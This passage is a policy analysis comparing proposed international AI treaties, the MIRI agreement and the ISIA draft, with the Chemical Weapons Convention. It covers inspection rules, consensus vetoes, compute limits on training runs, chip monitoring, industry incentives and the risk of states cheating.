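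Some of the ISIA's other rules are tougher than the Convention's. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, while the Convention allows up to five days after the country learns of the request. Officials could also search people leaving the site, as well as vehicles. The Council could propose an inspection based on the Secretariat's own analysis, without waiting for a government to accuse another. This might help overcome the reluctance to make accusations that has left the OPCW's procedure unused. Other rules are weaker. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists the agency maintains. Unlike the Convention, the ISIA also limits the challenge inspections a country has to accept to 20 a year, unless the Council raises the limit.

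Under the MIRI agreement, the inspection would probably never begin. Article X requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and under Article III a proposal fails if the members cannot reach consensus. Neither article makes an exception for a member under suspicion, so China could lawfully block an inspection of its own territory. A site in a third country would be easier to inspect because that country has no vote, though either power could still block an inspection of an ally.

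Barring suspected members from voting would not fix this. On a council of two, it would let the accuser decide alone, and neither government is likely to sign an agreement that gives its rival that power. The OPCW can exclude both parties to a dispute because 39 other members remain.

Article X makes this problem worse because it forbids the Technical Body to filter or withhold information from either country. If Washington gave the Technical Body its evidence, Beijing would have to receive it too. The same article promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the text doesn't explain how the Technical Body could share everything with Beijing and still protect a Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese data centre.

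The United States would still have its satellites and spies, and it could treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. Its next steps would be sanctions and, as a last resort, a Protective Action. Both drafts let a state take such action on its own judgement. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but in the MIRI version the state that acted could presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI presents verification as one of the alternatives that would help avert military conflict, but in a dispute between the two founding members, the veto removes verification, which is one of the most useful alternatives.

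Both drafts thus reverse the Convention's default while citing the Convention as their model. Their notes quote the part of the Convention's Article IX that gives each state the right to request an inspection anywhere on another's territory, but omit the rest of the sentence, which adds the right to have the inspection carried out without delay. The notes do not explain the reversal, and MIRI's 2026 summary repeats both the precedent and the requirement of unanimous approval.

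An approval vote would usefully screen out requests meant to expose a rival's military or commercial secrets. A simple majority can also be reached, as when well over half of the OPCW's Council voted against Syria in 2016 and 2020. But Syria had few supporters on the Council, and many governments would hesitate to vote to send inspectors into China or the United States.

### What others have drawn from the OPCW

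At least one of the MIRI drafters, Peter Barnett, had come across the Convention's actual rule. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, states it correctly. It examines the OPCW alongside the IAEA, the START nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, covering each one's powers, governance and handling of violations.

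The firmest lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is that an AI agreement needs inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union, while a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors exposed it. The contrast is persuasive, but Wasil and colleagues overreach when they count the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections, which it has never used, among the powers that made such treaties effective. Routine inspections and the verified destruction of stockpiles are much better evidence that inspections work.

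Wasil and colleagues observe that both the OPCW and the IAEA reserve seats for technologically advanced states, and they suggest permanent seats or extra voting power for the leaders in AI. They also warn about consensus decision-making, which Russia has used to obstruct updates to the Wassenaar control lists, pushing other governments to make their own rules outside the arrangement. A treaty between two powers can avoid this gridlock but may collapse when relations worsen, as inspections under New START did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The MIRI agreement risks both gridlock and collapse. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Syrian case that a body that depends on the Security Council for enforcement can end in deadlock, but they leave open which powers an AI agency should hold itself.

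Other papers cite the OPCW as an example without copying its organs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. It cites the Convention and the OPCW, along with the nuclear regime and Wassenaar, to show that law, verification and institutions can jointly control a dangerous technology. The paper is only partly independent support for MIRI's approach, because most of its eleven mechanisms come from earlier work by MIRI researchers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes verification by the OPCW and the IAEA as indispensable but argues that enforcement falters when great powers quarrel.

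The IAEA remains a more common reference for AI treaty proposals than the Chemical Weapons Organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several draft treaties, including the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for an international AI safety agency and Tolga Bilge's for a safety and cooperation commission, and names the IAEA as the relevant existing institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is widespread but is much criticised because AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on the danger. Many of the scholars it surveys oppose copying any single institution. In that survey, the Chemical Weapons Convention appears mainly in research on arms control for military AI, alongside the biological weapons treaty and the nuclear arms agreements.

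UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for AI oversight and verification without prescribing a council-and-secretariat structure. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In that speech he drew comparisons with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy when discussing how to hold manufacturers to account. To build cooperation, he pointed to two existing UN initiatives, a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific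 panel that gives them all the same evidence.

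## Where does the comparison with chemical weapons hold, and where does it fail?

### Checking chips instead of chemicals

An OPCW inspector can ask for a sample from a reaction vessel and find out whether it contains a nerve agent precursor. An AI model offers no equivalent. It is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers set through an enormous calculation called training. Anyone with a copy can make more, and the chips that did the calculation look the same afterwards. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would preferably limit what models can do, but it concedes that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

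Both AI drafts therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers may use up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the training run in advance and submit to approval and monitoring. Larger runs are illegal, as is adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the treaty. These limits are tight enough that they would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

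Governments must also put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with an undeclared one would be slow. Scher and colleagues add a limit on a cluster's memory, to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run across many small clusters.

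In outline, this resembles the Convention's treatment of a Schedule 2 chemical, which a state must declare above one quantity and open to inspection above a higher one. ISIA members would register the location, type and number of their chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. But the Convention allows any quantity of phosgene that fits a lawful purpose, whereas both drafts ban a run above 10²⁴ FLOP whatever it is for, unless the agency makes an exception. Under both drafts, anyone who breaks the limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to judge intentions, but the ban covers harmless models and could miss a dangerous one that needed little computation.

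Inspectors would also have to watch a chip site much more closely than a chemical plant. A chip can train an illegal model one week and run a chatbot the next, so inspectors would learn little from two visits a year. The ISIA could station staff at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a declared workload at its own facility to see whether the results match. Rerunning is the closest equivalent to testing a chemical sample, though it can only check work that the operator has declared.

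Continuous monitoring has precedents, mostly outside chemical weapons control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked every truck that left. In the paper's data on 33 arms control treaties, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. A declared data centre would have more in common with a nuclear plant monitored by IAEA cameras than with a chemical plant.

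*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable problems in checking AI hardware would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. The preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data. The ISIA's drafters cite an estimate that building good monitoring into the chips themselves would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards it.

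Undeclared sites are a harder problem. The same nuclear study notes that governments once assumed their intelligence agencies would find secret facilities, but the agencies failed to do so in Iraq. The ISIA's drafters think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

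The comparison fails for AI models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them to the public. The OPCW confirmed that declared chemical stockpiles had been destroyed, but no inspector could confirm that every copy of these models had been deleted, so the draft treaties restrict further training instead.

### Would AI companies accept inspectors?

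Andersson Sundén and his co-authors think civilian use is a harder problem for AI, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. That contrast relies on sarin, the easiest chemical case. Phosgene and thiodiglycol have ordinary industrial uses, and most of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2025 took place at plants that make chemicals not listed in the Convention's schedules. The Convention shows that international inspectors can routinely enter private commercial sites, and the ISIA draft likewise leaves large data centres in private hands.

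The chemical industry had good reasons to cooperate. American manufacturers helped shape the inspection rules and lobbied for ratification. The Convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members, so they would have lost business if the United States had stayed out, and joining cost them little because they did not sell nerve gas. The draft AI treaties copy this incentive by cutting non-members off from AI chips, but they would restrict companies far more. A leading developer could keep running its old models and renting out its chips, but it could no longer make its main product, a more capable model every few months. A trade association is unlikely to lobby for that. The prospect of inspection alone can provoke resistance. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information.

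Trade secrets are also harder to protect in AI. Managed access lets a chemical company hide its recipe because inspectors need to know only whether a prohibited chemical is present. An AI developer could not hide its training methods in the same way, because inspectors under the MIRI agreement would check that it had used only techniques on an approved list. For a mid-sized training run, the ISIA would receive all the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model.

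Staffing adds to the risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of expertise. An AI agency with the same pay and limit would train people in every company's methods and then lose them to rival companies.

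### How much do governments want the weapon?

Governments banned chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain this by military value. Nuclear weapons have unique political uses, whereas the major powers could do without chemical weapons, and arms control "is most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable". They liken AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that no country would give up. A July 2026 article from NIPP, an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. It adds that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind.

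Governments that could supposedly do without chemical weapons still built up vast stockpiles, and Assad valued his enough to risk keeping some. The drafts also leave most present uses of AI alone, and they do count and cap chips. Lamberth and Scharre themselves observe that a weapon can be easier to ban before armies depend on it, as happened with blinding lasers. Nobody has superintelligence yet, but each step towards it may be very useful, so a government that stopped early would be giving up more than a hypothetical weapon.

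Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more exact account. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches for cheating. In each round, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the value that the deal creates and that cheating would put at risk, G is what the cheater would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

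[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the deal holds as long as G is no more than 38. If the chance is 0.8, that limit rises to 92. Even if detection is certain, the limit is only 110, because the effort might succeed before anyone could respond.

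For a major power in the 1990s, the gain from cheating, G, was small for chemical weapons. If superintelligence promised lasting dominance over every rival, G could be too large for any inspections to deter cheating. The draft AI treaties rest on the belief that superintelligence would kill whoever built it along with everyone else, which would make G negative and give governments that shared the belief little reason to cheat. Any government that doubted it would have a very strong reason to cheat, so the drafts depend heavily on persuading governments of the danger.

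Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections, which raise τ, can also expose a state to attack, and that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it no longer had weapons programmes to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without entering a shipyard.

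Chemical weapons inspections face less of this trade-off. Scholars of dual-use technology separate two difficulties. Military activity can be hard to tell from civilian activity, and an inspection might reveal many other secrets. Chemical weapons present the first difficulty but much less of the second on the military side, since a visit to a pesticide plant reveals little about other military technology, such as submarines. AI presents both, because one data centre might serve intelligence analysts, military planners and thousands of companies. The ISIA draft allows lighter monitoring at sites that are sensitive for national security, which would make them attractive places to cheat.

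The Convention also dates from an unusually favourable decade for such agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Conditions can change, though. According to the New Books Network summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political upheaval can make agreements between rivals possible.

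### Keeping the rules current

Any State Party can propose a change to the Convention's schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to assess the consequences, and the Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council supports the change and no State Party objects within another 90 days, the change passes and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. If any State Party objects, the next Conference decides the proposal as a matter of substance. Even an uncontested change can therefore take about a year.

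The members first changed the schedules in November 2019, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. They added several groups of chemicals, including the Novichok family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. The additions took effect in June 2020. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the purpose-based definition had always made Novichoks illegal as weapons. But states did not have to declare them as scheduled chemicals until 2020.

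AI develops much faster than chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that its capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. An uncontested change to the schedules can take a year, and at that rate the computation needed would fall by two thirds in that time. It would fall by less than a tenth in 30 days, the period for which both draft AI treaties let the Director-General change the limits alone.

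If that trend continued under a treaty, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to keep the same control. Both drafts therefore ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs. The Convention has no similar ban on chemical research for peaceful purposes.

A limit on training may also leave gaps. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters. The AI drafts define training as computation that changes a model's weights, so their FLOP limits do not cover improvements that come from using a finished model differently. In August 2025 the ISIA's drafters thought monitoring was easier because running existing models would not obviously do much to advance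 superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, an agency would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train it, which would require more invasive measures.

The OPCW has a way of keeping up with science and recently applied it to AI. The Director-General set up a temporary working group under the Scientific Advisory Board, and the group heard from outside experts and Secretariat staff. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI can speed up the design of toxic chemicals, including ones outside the schedules. It also warned that remotely controlled automated laboratories could change the signs inspectors use to recognise weapons work. It recommended continued monitoring, because no single assessment would stay adequate, and proposed sharing indicators of misuse with member states.

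This informs governments well, but the experts can only advise, and the members still decide on any change to the schedules. The report also casts some doubt on the view of Andersson Sundén and colleagues that the Convention's 1997 procedures are still largely valid because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. The drafts' emergency power would let an AI agency act on technical advice within a day, which the OPCW cannot do.

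### Can the treaty survive cheating?

The Convention survived years of chemical attacks by Syria, one of its members. The attacks killed and injured people, but they did not give Assad power over the rest of the world, and the other members kept destroying their stocks. The ISIA's drafters, by contrast, write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", and they compare a single case to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

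On that view, the OPCW's record is not reassuring. Its investigators took more than nine years to attribute the Kafr Zeita attack. The ISIA's drafters are not sure anyone could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would complete an illegal 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days.

The comparison is less bleak if the limits leave a margin of safety. The drafters chose 10²⁴ because they expected models below it to be harmless with 2025 methods, so one illegal run slightly above the limit should not be fatal. The agency could catch some violations late and still prevent the worst outcomes. But the margin shrinks as methods improve, and nobody knows how large it was at first. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement.

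Low tolerance for cheating could itself lead to war, because inspections rarely provide certainty. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors in Iraq never had enough access to reassure the world that its weapons programmes had ended, and that this contributed to the 2003 war. Both draft AI treaties permit military strikes on credible evidence of a serious violation. A government that believed one missed data centre could end humanity might treat weak evidence as credible.

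### A few companies and two countries

Advanced AI chips have a much narrower supply chain than chemicals, which are produced across the world. According to the ISIA draft's 2025 figures, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip before it reached a customer. They would still have to trace the chips already sold, and inspection would become harder if other countries built their own factories.

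Concentration also makes negotiation easier at first. Lamberth and Scharre note that arms control works better when fewer countries need to agree, and that during the Cold War the two superpowers could draft even worldwide treaties and get other countries to join. The United States and China could do the same for AI, but other countries would eventually have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

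An OPCW-style council suits an industry with many important producer countries, none of which needs a permanent seat. The United States and China would probably be much less willing to submit their AI industries to such a council, because either could go two years without a seat. But if the two countries keep control for themselves, there is much less reason to have an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states inspect each other under 95 per cent of the bilateral arrangements in their data, while international bodies supply the inspectors in almost half of the multilateral ones.

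They conclude that AI needs a multilateral body modelled on the OPCW, but with automatic challenge inspections. Unusual computing activity would trigger them, because governments hesitate to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. This would help with a suspicious site in a small country under American or Chinese protection. If the site were in the United States or China, the inspectors would still need that government to let them in.
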